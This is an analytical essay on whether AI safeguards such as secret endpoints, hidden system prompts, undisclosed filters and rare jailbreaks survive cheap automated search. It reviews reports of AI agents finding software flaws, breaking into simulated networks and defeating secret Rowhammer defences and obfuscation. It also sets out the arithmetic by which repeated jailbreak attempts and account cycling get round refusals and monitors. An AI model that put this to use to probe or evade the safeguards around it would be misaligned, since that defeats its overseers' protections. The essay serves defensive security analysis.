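# Which AI safeguards survive when automated agents make exhaustive search nearly free

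## When does a safeguard depend on search being costly?

Companies that offer AI models use safeguards to keep outsiders from accessing models they have no right to use, or to keep ordinary users from getting harmful help from models they may use. Some safeguards block even attackers who know where to look, while others rely on few people having the patience to find a way in. Security specialists call the second approach "security by obscurity", which means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works or where it is.

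A safeguard may have held up because there was no way past it, or because searching for one would have taken people too much time and effort. An AI agent, meaning an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one, can now do much of that searching, so it matters a good deal which reason applies.

Four safeguards on AI systems raise this worry. One is the secrecy of an endpoint, the network address where a program accepts requests. A company might put an unreleased model behind an address that only its staff have, with no password. Another is the rarity of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. If a model refuses a dangerous request in almost every wording but answers one wording in ten thousand, ordinary users will probably never find it.

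Operators also hide instructions in the system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message. A shop might use one to forbid its chatbot from offering more than ten per cent off, and trust that customers who can't read the rule won't find a way to get the chatbot to break it. Finally, many providers run a filter (or classifier), a separate model or probe that flags or blocks harmful requests or answers. A provider might filter questions about explosives without publishing exactly what it blocks, so anyone looking for a gap has to guess.

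These measures are friction to the extent that they work only by making the attacker search for longer. Friction makes an attack slow or tedious but not impossible. A hard barrier, such as a correctly enforced access check, is one that an attacker cannot overcome through more attempts alone. The AI developer Anthropic also draws this distinction. The same product can have both kinds of protection. If the company with the unreleased model adds a proper login, its secret address adds only a little more protection.

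### Secret designs and secret keys

In January 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use in the field in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble.

Kerckhoffs objected to secrecy about the material parts of a system, such as its tables, codebooks and devices. He expressly excluded the key, the short piece of information that two correspondents share and can change at will. He objected because an army has to give its codebooks to many officers, and the enemy may capture one in any engagement, even if every clerk is honest. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

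In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the American mathematician Claude Shannon turned the advice into a working assumption that "the enemy knows the system being used". He expected readers to object that real codebreakers often don't know it. He replied that any secret system is eventually found out, so the pessimistic assumption is realistic in the long run. He added that keeping the system secret usually adds less protection than it seems to, because an attacker can treat the choice of system as a small addition to the key.

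Entropy measures how unpredictable a secret is, in bits, and each added bit doubles the number of possibilities. If the attacker thinks three types of cipher are equally likely, hiding the type triples the possibilities, which adds about 1.6 bits. In one of Shannon's examples, a key he calls small already has 88 bits.

*Security by Obscurity*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives two reasons why a key makes a better secret than a design. First, people can easily use different keys in different places, so the loss of one does limited damage, whereas changing a design is hard. Second, if a machine picks the key at random, anyone can work out how much guessing it would take to find it, which nobody can do for a design.

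Judged this way, the four AI safeguards look weak. A system prompt and a filter's rules are parts of a design. An address is close to a key if it is long and random, but not if it follows the company's usual naming habits. The defender neither chose the rare jailbreak phrasing nor knows it, so it is more like an undiscovered flaw than a secret.

Cryptographers also assume a more ingenious attacker than designers of the other safeguards usually do. They assume the attacker has limited computing power but, as Pavlovic (2011) observes in *Gaming security by obscurity*, they also assume the attacker will find any workable method of breaking the system. Pavlovic calls this attacker an "omnipotent programmer". Real attackers were far less capable, which is partly why keeping a design secret helped protect it. An agent that can write and test its own programs narrows that gap.

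### What hiding is worth

Hiding a system's design can still help. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) call this idea "in a technical sense correct" in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, which compares transparency in computer security and in AI. If engineers build a system as well as they know how and then don't publish the design, attackers must first work out how it operates, which may well slow them down.

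Making obscurity the main protection is a mistake. Hall and colleagues call such reliance risky at best, and at worst a source of false confidence. They add that decades of experience show that secrecy indirectly weakens designs, because outsiders who might have reported a flaw never see it. A flaw is a vulnerability even if no one has published an attack, and hiding the system does not stop a malicious person from finding it. Cheap search strengthens their point, because obscurity only delays attackers, and the length of the delay depends on the attackers' costs, which the defender does not control.

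Defenders of secret designs have a better argument than that secrecy delays attackers. In a 1975 paper on protecting computer information, which Levchenko reproduces in *Principles* (2017), the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued that a design should not be secret and that protection should rest on keys or passwords. But they noted in a footnote that some people, especially those used to military security, still wanted the design kept secret. These people accepted that a mechanism must not depend on attackers' ignorance, but thought secrecy could make breaking in harder and, above all, increase the risk of getting caught. That argument holds only if someone is watching for break-ins. Sometimes, too, a key can't replace secrecy. As CITP remarks, an admiral can't encrypt a troopship and has to hide its route.

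There is also a theoretical case that secrecy can do net harm. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, model hackers who each choose a system to examine. Good hackers report the flaws they find, while bad hackers exploit them and usually stand to gain more. Closed systems take more effort to examine than open ones, and this deters good hackers more than bad ones. With enough hackers, a bad hacker is therefore more likely to find the flaw first in a closed system than in an open one.

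The proof assumes, among other things, that examining an open system costs nothing for at least a fraction of the good hackers. The result does not automatically carry over if everyone faces a small cost. The proof also assumes that closed systems cost more to examine. If agents make that cost trivial for everyone, the harm that Park and Park describe should shrink, and so should the deterrence that made secrecy attractive.

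### The arithmetic of trying

Suppose each try costs c and succeeds with probability p, regardless of how earlier tries went. Let E be the attacker's expected total cost of succeeding. The first try costs c, and with probability 1 − p it fails and the attacker is back at the start, so E = c + (1 − p)E, which gives E = c/p. The chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success within n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

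Suppose each attempt to get past a model's refusals has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If a person writes each attempt and reads each answer, at ten dollars of effort per attempt, the expected cost of a success is about 100,000 dollars. If a program does the same work for a tenth of a cent per attempt, the expected cost falls to about 10 dollars, even though the model is just as resistant. Ten thousand attempts succeed only about 63 per cent of the time, so an attacker who wants a 95 per cent chance needs roughly 30,000 attempts, which would cost 300,000 dollars by hand or 30 dollars by machine.

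The machine price applies only when the searcher has a checker, an automatic test of whether an attempt succeeded. If only an expert can tell a real success from a plausible failure, c includes the expert's time and stays high even when a program can generate attempts cheaply.

A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and an attacker who tries them in turn will on average find the right one after trying half of them. Even at a trillionth of a dollar per guess, the search would cost about 10^26 dollars on average, roughly a trillion times the yearly output of the world economy.

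If the price of each attempt falls by a factor of 10,000, a safeguard loses the protection of about 13 bits of entropy. That is all the protection a model has if one phrasing in 10,000 jailbreaks it. A 128-bit key becomes as strong as a 115-bit key was at the old price. The key's owner can more than make up the loss by adding 14 random bits, but nobody has a comparable way to make jailbreaks rarer.

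Saltzer and Schroeder observed that the same password can be adequate or inadequate depending on how fast an attacker can guess. There are 456,976 possible four-letter passwords. They thought such a password might be adequate against someone who has to type each guess at a terminal, since trying them all at ten seconds per guess would take about 53 days without sleep. A computer making a million guesses a second would try them all in less than half a second.

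They also recognized the limits of this kind of calculation. With many protection mechanisms, systematic guessing may be logically incapable of success; in the terms above, p is zero and no budget helps. A hard barrier can still have a searchable flaw in its construction, so the attacker can only look for such a flaw or wait for a hardware failure. It is very hard to estimate reliably how long either will take.

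Friction also protects less than c/p suggests because an attacker can search once and reuse the result. Some experts in Kerckhoffs's day held that a military order needs to stay secret for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough. Kerckhoffs found this plausible but wrong. Some messages matter for longer, such as a besieged commander's report to the army coming to relieve the city. Worse, once the enemy has broken one message, he can immediately read every later message in the same key. Similarly, an attacker who finds an undisclosed address can keep using it until the owner moves the service, and one who finds a universal jailbreak, which works across many harmful requests, can keep using it until the developer blocks it.

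### Four questions

The formula assumes that attackers learn nothing from a failed try and that trying has no consequences. In real attacks, failures often teach the attacker something, and tries often have consequences. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2001) centers his account of when hiding helps on similar factors: whether an attack is the first or one of many, what attackers learn from attacking, and how they pass it on. For an AI safeguard, four questions address most of these issues.

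1. How many possibilities are there? The number that counts is the number an attacker has to take seriously. Twenty random characters leave vastly more of them than a twenty-character address made up of ordinary product words.

2. What does a try cost? The answer should include computing, access to the system, and the work of checking whether the try succeeded. It should also use the attacker's current price, since a figure based on human wages may be wrong by a factor of thousands.

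3. What does a failed try reveal? What an attacker learns from a failure is feedback, and it can matter more than price. Shannon considered a cipher with 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10^26. A machine testing a million keys a second would need trillions of years to find the right one, because ruling out a single key teaches the codebreaker almost nothing. But if each test can show which half of the remaining keys contains the right one, 88 tests are enough. A filter that returns a bare refusal is closer to the first situation, and one that returns a numerical score may be closer to the second.

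4. Is a try noticed and punished? Suppose the one-in-10,000 phrasing sits behind a monitor that catches one failed attempt in a hundred and closes the account. The attacker then has only about a 1 per cent chance of succeeding before losing any given account, and will go through about 100 accounts on average. If a new account costs 20 dollars, a search that cost 10 dollars now costs about 2,000. If new accounts are free and nobody connects them to each other, it still costs about 10.

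## How cheap has searching for weaknesses become?

The formula c/p is only as accurate as the prices used in it. The best-documented prices come from searches for vulnerabilities in ordinary software, because several teams have published how many attempts they made, what they paid and what they found. Searching for a flaw in an operating system differs from searching for a jailbreak, but in both cases a program makes many attempts and most of them fail.

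### A thousand runs at OpenBSD

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into software that the company gave it only to selected organisations, through a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how they used it to look for previously unreported flaws.

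The researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. The agent read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and finally reported either a bug or that it had found nothing. Many copies worked in parallel, each on a different file, so they were less likely to all find the same bug. To avoid paying to search every file, the researchers first had the model rate the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain something interesting, then started with the highest-rated ones. A final agent read the reports and discarded bugs that were real but unimportant.

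About a thousand of these runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000. They turned up a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service uses, cost roughly $10,000 and found several flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 16 years. That flaw was much less serious, and the researchers thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

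The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under 50 dollars, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody can know in advance which run will succeed. The cost of finding the flaw should therefore include all thousand runs, which averaged about 20 dollars each. Someone with 50 dollars could have paid for only two or three of them and would almost certainly have missed the flaw.

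However, 20,000 dollars overstates the cost for an attacker who would accept any flaw. The search produced several dozen findings, at several hundred dollars each, although the 27-year-old flaw was the most serious of them. A run at OpenBSD still cost about 20,000 times as much as a try in the earlier jailbreak example, which cost a tenth of a cent, because an agent has to read and test a good deal of code before it can report anything.

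### Better attempts, then cheaper ones

For years, researchers had tested FFmpeg by fuzzing, which means feeding a program millions of randomly generated files and watching for crashes. Each attempt cost far less than 20 dollars, but none exposed the 16-year-old flaw that a few hundred agent runs found. The agents' advantage in this case was therefore a higher chance of success per attempt (p) rather than a lower cost per attempt (c). That should worry anyone who has measured a safeguard by random trials, because p depends on the searcher as well as the target.

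A test on the Firefox browser gives some idea of how fast p can change. Carlini and colleagues gave two models flaws that Mozilla had already patched in Firefox's JavaScript engine and asked for working exploits. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced 2 in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. If both made about the same number of attempts, the chance of success rose roughly ninetyfold. The test measures only the change between models. It left out the browser's sandbox, which confines an attacker who has taken over part of the browser, so the 181 exploits would not necessarily let an attacker take over a Firefox user's computer.

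Success at the hardest level also remained rare. When the same team made one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets, while the two older models had taken control of none. Several thousand scans of the Linux kernel did not produce a working remote attack.

Within three months, other researchers had lowered the price without using a stronger model. In *Antiproof*, Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues (2026) had language models write reusable detectors for known kinds of flaw. The detectors scan a whole codebase at very little cost, and an agent checks only what they flag. The system scanned OpenBSD for $612 with an ordinary OpenAI coding model, and 50 widely used projects, including OpenBSD, for $2,828.

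The comparison with Anthropic's 20,000 dollars somewhat overstates the newer system's advantage. The 612 dollars cover scanning and checking but not the earlier work of building the detectors, and the 27-year-old flaw was already public by then. Shakevsky and colleagues put the cost of finding it again at 46 cents, but that figure also relies on hindsight. Still, *Revelio* (2026), a second project, also reports low costs, with 19 previously unknown memory flaws found for 300 dollars in total, or about 16 dollars each.

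### Telling a real flaw from a plausible one

Most of these searches looked for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't touch. A tool called AddressSanitizer checks for these errors very reliably by crashing the program as soon as one occurs, so a machine can separate real bugs from false reports. Carlini and colleagues had seen no false alarms in FFmpeg, and when they sent Mozilla 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, all 112 were real.

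Logic errors are harder to detect because they don't cause a crash. A login page with a logic error may run smoothly and still let in someone who has no password. The error is a gap between what the code does and what its designers wanted, and no general-purpose tool can detect that. Mythos Preview found many such errors, including ways to skip a login completely, but the researchers could no longer confirm its reports with near certainty. Shakevsky and colleagues describe a logic error in a remote-login program that exposed more than 212,000 devices to complete takeover, and crash-based tools would not have caught it.

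Checkers can catch some of these errors. The Antiproof system sets up a working copy of the target and gives an agent a challenge it can meet only by gaining a forbidden ability, such as reading a protected file. A person has to review the set-up, but can then reuse it for many suspected flaws. The method covers several common kinds of harm, but an expert may have to design a new checker for any other kind.

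This filtering removed nearly all of the 17,574 suspected flaws found in the scan of 50 projects. The crash checker accepted evidence for 1,212 of them, and the tougher test of what an attacker could do accepted 510. Because time was limited, the researchers selected only 100 to review by hand. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), which covers targets from operating systems to web applications, also finds that running the program to test each suspected flaw can greatly reduce false reports.

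Automatic checking also has a cost. In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 300 runs in which a small model searched open-source projects for weaknesses. In an average run, the model formed 32 suspicions and started checking 24. It gave up on 63 per cent of the checks it started. Checking took about 74 per cent of the time, and checking a suspicion cost 11 times as much as forming one.

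The same team then tried to make checking harder by adding decoys, harmless code that looked vulnerable, to 33 projects. With the same budget as before, agents found between 39 and 60 per cent fewer real flaws, and still found 37 per cent fewer when told there might be decoys. This is good evidence that agents can think of many more possible flaws than their budget lets them check.

Human checking is slower still. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security ten days after the Mythos announcement, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained that Anthropic had not said how often the model flagged sound code. Anthropic had reported that contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of them. But that figure is weak evidence about the reports the contractors did not review.

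According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), outside reviewers had examined 6,376 of Anthropic's vulnerability candidates by 2 November and confirmed 94 per cent of those. The security company VulnCheck questions that rate in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It asks how the rate accounts for 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, and notes that the developers of curl, a file-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of VulnCheck's figures against Anthropic's, concludes that only part of the criticism is justified.

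Even if the 94 per cent figure is right for the reports that people reviewed, it may be too high for the rest, because Anthropic says it sends the most severe findings to reviewers first. Most candidates, 31,590 of them, are still unreviewed. Between 26 August and 2 November the number of reviewed candidates rose by 1,368, or about 20 a day. At that rate, reviewing the rest would take more than four years, even if the search added no new ones.

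This bottleneck hinders attackers less than defenders, because an attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender would like to confirm every flaw.

### From single flaws to whole networks

A flaw in one program seldom gets attackers everything they want, so they usually have to move through a network of machines. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures how well models can do that. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. The model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step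 AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version finished in 6 of 10.

These simulated networks had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

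AISI then spent five months building a harder test. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, broke in on all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the median cost and time of a successful run as 429 dollars and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, and 168 dollars and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra.

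*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about 50 dollars. The lucky OpenBSD run cost the same, but the figure is much less misleading here because every run succeeded. The expected cost of a success is therefore close to the cost of a single run. Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78 per cent, but even that rate would raise the expected cost only from 168 dollars to about 215.

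GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to break into this network failed, so the price of a break-in with that model was unknown and possibly unlimited. With the next model it was 429 dollars. A defender who planned to act once the price had gradually fallen far enough would have had no warning.

It is uncertain how far this applies to a real company. A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network ran automatic protection software, but no human or AI responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that clashed with the test equipment, and the machines lacked the latest patches. The network was also small and used no cloud services, which is unusual today. On the other hand, Zorz notes that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have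 improved the models' results.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, worked with OpenAI on a different trial, which set GPT-6 Astra against current commercial and open-source products, again with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its successful runs would have been substantially cheaper if both models had the same price per unit of text. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite", and GPT-6 Astra had no success against fully hardened targets. That failure is hard to reconcile with its perfect record on Zero Energy. Perhaps the two organisations mean different things by "hardened", and the router mistake may account for some of the gap.

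### Where "nearly free" stops being true

For a criminal group or a government, $168 is almost nothing and $20,000 is not much. So "nearly free" is a fair description of searching when the software is familiar, the searcher runs it on their own machines, and they have a good checker, though any of these conditions can fail.

Schneier and Lie argue that language models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers, the Linux kernel and popular open-source projects. They expect Mythos to be weakest on products that few people have written about, such as industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banking software. But they point out that an attacker who knows such a field well could supply the missing knowledge and let the model do the rest, so the obstacle is the cost of hiring an expert.

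This prediction is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Mythos Preview failed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is little evidence about control systems. The newer version completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. Obscure software may also contain more easy bugs because fewer people have looked for them. The searcher's need for something to test on is a more dependable obstacle. Shakevsky and colleagues left closed-source products to future work and warned that their checks may go wrong when a target depends on special hardware that is hard to imitate.

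The researchers ran their searches on systems they controlled, where a failed attempt wastes only computing time. On someone else's live network, it can also alert the owner and end the attacker's access. AISI's published tests don't measure that risk, since the first simulated networks had no penalty for setting off alarms and Zero Energy had nobody to respond to them. AISI also switched off the OpenAI models' own safeguards, which a member of the public would have to get past or avoid by using another model.

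Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency says that AI has made attackers faster and more persistent and has cut their costs, largely because they can combine freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. This makes economic sense, because known flaws can be cheap to exploit. Carlini and colleagues used Mythos Preview to turn one already published Linux flaw into a complicated working exploit in less than a day, for under 2,000 dollars. As long as many organisations leave known flaws open, most attackers have little reason to pay for a thousand runs to search for an unknown one.

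## Does keeping a design or source code secret still help?

In most of the cheap searches for flaws described above, the agents could read the source code because the software was open source. Many companies keep their code and designs secret, expecting this to slow attackers down. How much it does depends on what attackers can get instead, which may be a device to experiment on, a copy of the program in machine code, or only a few numbers produced by a secret process.

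### Memory chips with secret defences

The most direct test concerns Rowhammer, a weakness in computer memory. Memory chips store data in rows of cells. If a program accesses one row thousands of times in a fraction of a second, it can flip bits in neighbouring rows, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. An attacker may be able to use this to alter someone else's data. Manufacturers therefore build in defences that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours before any bit flips. The industry treats the secrecy of these defences as an extra layer of protection.

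In *AI Agents Can Defeat Security by Obscurity for Rowhammer Defenses*, Saroiu, Wolman and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) asked whether keeping a defence's design secret still helps. They had agents attack seven defences with full (white-box), partial (grey-box) or no (black-box) knowledge of the design. The agents looked for sequences of memory accesses that would flip bits, trigger as many protective refreshes as possible, or keep the memory controller, the circuit that manages the memory, waiting as long as possible. The last two goals matter because part of the memory is unavailable during a protective refresh, so forcing many of them slows the machine down.

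The agents reached their goals no matter how much information the researchers withheld. Saroiu and colleagues concluded that designers should not count secrecy as a layer of defence.

All seven defences were deliberately given too few resources to stop every attack, so the experiment doesn't show that agents can beat a strong Rowhammer defence. But weak defences are a fair test of secrecy, because secrecy can only help if there is a flaw to hide. If secrecy had worked, the agents would have succeeded when they could see the design and failed when they couldn't.

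It is less clear what would happen to a good defence with one subtle flaw, which an attacker experimenting blindly might take far longer to find. Attacks that succeeded in all three conditions may also have taken more effort in some than in others, so secrecy may still have caused some delay.

Rowhammer also suits blind search unusually well, because the attacker can read the memory back and see whether a bit has flipped. Programs exploited this before AI agents did. *From Fleet to Lab* (Taneja and Qureshi, 2026) cites two older tools that defeated the defences in commercial chips without any knowledge of their design, by trying access patterns until one worked. The paper also sorts attackers by whether they know the design and whether they adapt to what they observe. In every reported Rowhammer attack, the attackers knew the design, adapted, or did both, and hiding the design does little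 to stop an attacker who adapts.

Human researchers have defeated stronger secret defences too. In *Phoenix*, Meyer, Jattke and colleagues (2026) were the first to reverse-engineer the advanced defences in DDR5 memory. These had considerably fewer blind spots than those in the older DDR4, and the team's attack had to precisely track thousands of refresh operations to get past them. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes the result as the first Rowhammer attack to gain extra privileges on a standard desktop computer with DDR5 memory.

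Secrecy did make this work expensive. Google's researchers and their partners used specially built test platforms. Kaveh Razavi of ETH Zurich, who worked on the DDR5 attack, says in the abstract of an April talk, TU Graz's *Rowhammer bit flips a decade later* (2026), that memory is as insecure as it was ten years ago and that independent analysis is becoming too expensive for universities. This fits Park and Park's worry that closed systems deter people who would report a flaw more than people who would exploit it.

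Secrecy also hinders other defenders. Memory makers keep the internal layout of their chips secret, so a memory controller can't tell which rows are neighbours and can't refresh them directly. Saroiu, Wolman and Cojocar (2022) describe in *The Price of Secrecy* how this makes defences in the controller less efficient and introduces vulnerabilities.

### A defence that assumes the attacker knows

Microsoft published the method behind Sigries, a Rowhammer defence in its Azure Cobalt 200 chips, and assumed that attackers would know it. A small table counts accesses to the busiest rows. If an attack overwhelms the table, Sigries switches to sampling, refreshing the neighbouring rows with a small, fixed probability after each access.

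Sampling can work even if the attacker knows exactly how it operates. In Taneja and Qureshi's calculations, each access has a 1/150 chance of triggering a refresh, and an attacker needs 3,000 accesses without a refresh to flip a bit. The chance of that happening is (149/150)^3000, or about 1 in 500 million. An attacker who knows both numbers still can't predict which accesses will trigger a refresh. The only secret is the output of a random number generator, which serves as a key.

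But publication also helped outsiders find a flaw. Taneja and Qureshi report that protection weakens when Sigries switches back from sampling to counting, a step its designers had considered safe. They calculate that a suitable attack would cause a failure in about one second on average, compared with 13 years for sampling alone.

This is a calculation, not a demonstration on a real chip. Microsoft had not published the settings it uses, so Taneja and Qureshi estimated them. They found that even if one important setting were ten times larger, the average time would still be only about ten seconds. They also designed a replacement that fixes the weakness and needs less than half the storage.

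By publishing, Microsoft got a diagnosis and a proposed repair from people who had no wish to exploit the flaw. Secrecy might have kept the company safer for a while, especially since chips already in data centres are hard to change, but the black-box experiments give little reason to expect that the flaw would have stayed hidden.

### Programs sold without their source

Software companies usually keep their readable source code secret and ship only machine code, which computers can run but people find very hard to follow. Working out what a program does from its machine code has traditionally taken experts a lot of time.

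Carlini and colleagues found Mythos Preview extremely capable of writing plausible source code for closed-source programs. They gave the model both the reconstructed code and the original program and asked it to look for flaws. Because the reconstruction might be wrong, they asked it to check its suspicions against the original where appropriate. They repeated this many times, as they had with open-source projects.

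The searches found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems. Some would let an attacker take down servers remotely, while others gave full control of smartphones or extra privileges on desktop computers.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from OpenBSD. The flaws were still unpatched when Anthropic published its account, so the researchers withheld the details. They instead released cryptographic fingerprints of two documents, so that readers can later confirm the documents existed in April. They also gave no costs or success rates for this part of their work. The account shows that agents can search closed-source programs, but not how much more the search costs without the source code.

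Schneier's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, published the same day as these Anthropic results, lists how well AI performs on closed-source commercial software as "Unknown No. 1". He expected AI tools would soon be able to find flaws using only a copy of the shipped product. Anthropic's account suggests that one model already could. Schneier thought internet-connected devices such as cars and security cameras would be particularly vulnerable, because their software tends to be much lower in quality.

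Schneier's prediction applies only if the attacker has a copy of the software. He points out that attackers generally won't have a copy if the program was written for a single organisation. The same is true of software that runs only on a provider's own servers, as the filters around commercial AI models generally do. An outsider can only send requests and study the answers, and the provider may be watching.

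Secrecy can be valuable when a defender monitors for attacks. Suppose an attacker who knows the design needs 10 experiments to find a way in, one who doesn't needs 1,000, and a monitor catches one experiment in a hundred. The informed attacker has about a 90 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed, while the uninformed one has about 1 in 23,000. Without monitoring, secrecy only forces the uninformed attacker to make 990 more attempts, which an agent may be able to do for very little money.

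### Does scrambling the code help?

A company that has to ship its program can still obfuscate it, rewriting the code to do the same thing in a much more confusing way. Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* reports April 2026 tests of how well this works against Claude Opus 4.6, which Mythos Preview surpassed.

Elastic's researchers wrote a small program that checks a password, and used an academic tool called Tigress to make scrambled versions of it. The model had to work out the password by studying the program without running it. Another copy of the model supervised the attempts and stopped any that seemed to be repeating steps without making progress.

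Two of the 22 versions caused the tests to hang. The model solved 8 of the other 20: the unscrambled version, 4 of the 6 with one kind of scrambling, 3 of the 6 with two kinds, and none of the 7 with heavier combinations. Successes cost $2.39 on average, and failures cost $4.83.

Using more aggressive settings did not help as much as adding layers. The researchers took six scrambled versions that the model had solved and applied the most aggressive options, and the model solved all six again. In the worst case, the cost rose from $1.47 to $6.60 and the time from 8 minutes to 35. Even the most expensive success cost only about 15 times as much as the 43 cents needed to solve the unscrambled program, equivalent to about four bits of entropy.

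The researchers also used Opus 4.6 to design scrambling methods that target its own weaknesses. They gave each new version to a fresh copy of the model, read its reasoning to see what had revealed how the program worked, and had the model improve the disguise. One program sits inside 100,000 layers of encryption. A computer running the program can remove them quickly, but a model that can only read it has to work through every step itself, which is much slower. Planted clues also point to the wrong type of encryption. Elastic reports that the best of its methods completely defeated the model's analysis, although hidden instructions telling the model to stop never worked.

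Some obfuscation defeated a capable model in April 2026, and it was cheap to make. Elastic's researchers concluded that obfuscation remains useful against anyone who has to analyse large numbers of programs at low cost. That includes security companies like Elastic, which have to examine malicious programs whose makers also obfuscate their code. But someone who wants to analyse one valuable program can afford to spend far more than six dollars on it.

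The gain will probably be short-lived. Elastic's researchers expect the model could have solved more versions with a larger budget and some guidance. The ban on running the program also favoured the defender, since an attacker with a copy can usually run it on a spare machine. Elastic thinks its approach could also produce defences against attackers who run the program, but it had no time to try.

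More importantly, the new methods exploit the limits of one model, such as how much text it can keep in view and its tendency to take shortcuts. A company can scramble its next release differently, but it can't change copies it has already sold. An attacker can keep one of those and try again whenever a better model comes out, so the scrambling may protect a program only until the next strong model. Cojocar and Leong (2026), two Intel employees, remark in *Rowhammer*, a review of lessons from that field, that security assumptions have a "finite lifespan".

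### The seeds of the US elliptic curves

In October 2026 a model reconstructed a secret process using only its published results. Many digital signatures, which prove that a message comes from the holder of a private key, rely on equations called elliptic curves. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of curves for everyone to use. Each came with a "seed", a number that is scrambled, or "hashed", to help determine the curve. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from.

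Hashing makes it hard to choose a particular curve in advance, but an agency that knew of a secret weakness could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve. Cook (2026) notes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that people had reason to be suspicious, because the NSA did put a backdoor in a different standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

According to the best available account, Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, made the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves by hashing a joke, perhaps about giving himself and a colleague a raise. Solinas died in early 2023, and the colleague no longer remembered the details. Later that year, the cryptography engineer Valsorda offered a reward for recovering the phrases in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, and described the task as a historical password-cracking challenge.

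Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock, not from phrases. Valsorda wrote his own version of the procedure to verify the result, dated the seeds to 1997–98 and paid the bounty (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026).

A 160-bit seed has 2^160 possible values, or about 10^48. But the starting point was a time from a clock that counts whole seconds, and 1997 and 1998 together contain only about 63 million seconds. For anyone who knows the method and the rough date, the starting point therefore has about 26 bits of entropy. A computer testing a million starting times a second could try them all in about a minute and recognise the right one by comparing the output with the published seeds. The calculation was always easy, but the people searching had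 been looking for a sentence rather than a time.

Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that an internal research version of Claude solved the problem in under 30 minutes, and that the employee who posed it had not mentioned the theory about phrases. The model may have benefited from not having a misleading lead. A single success is also little evidence of how often a model would solve such a puzzle.

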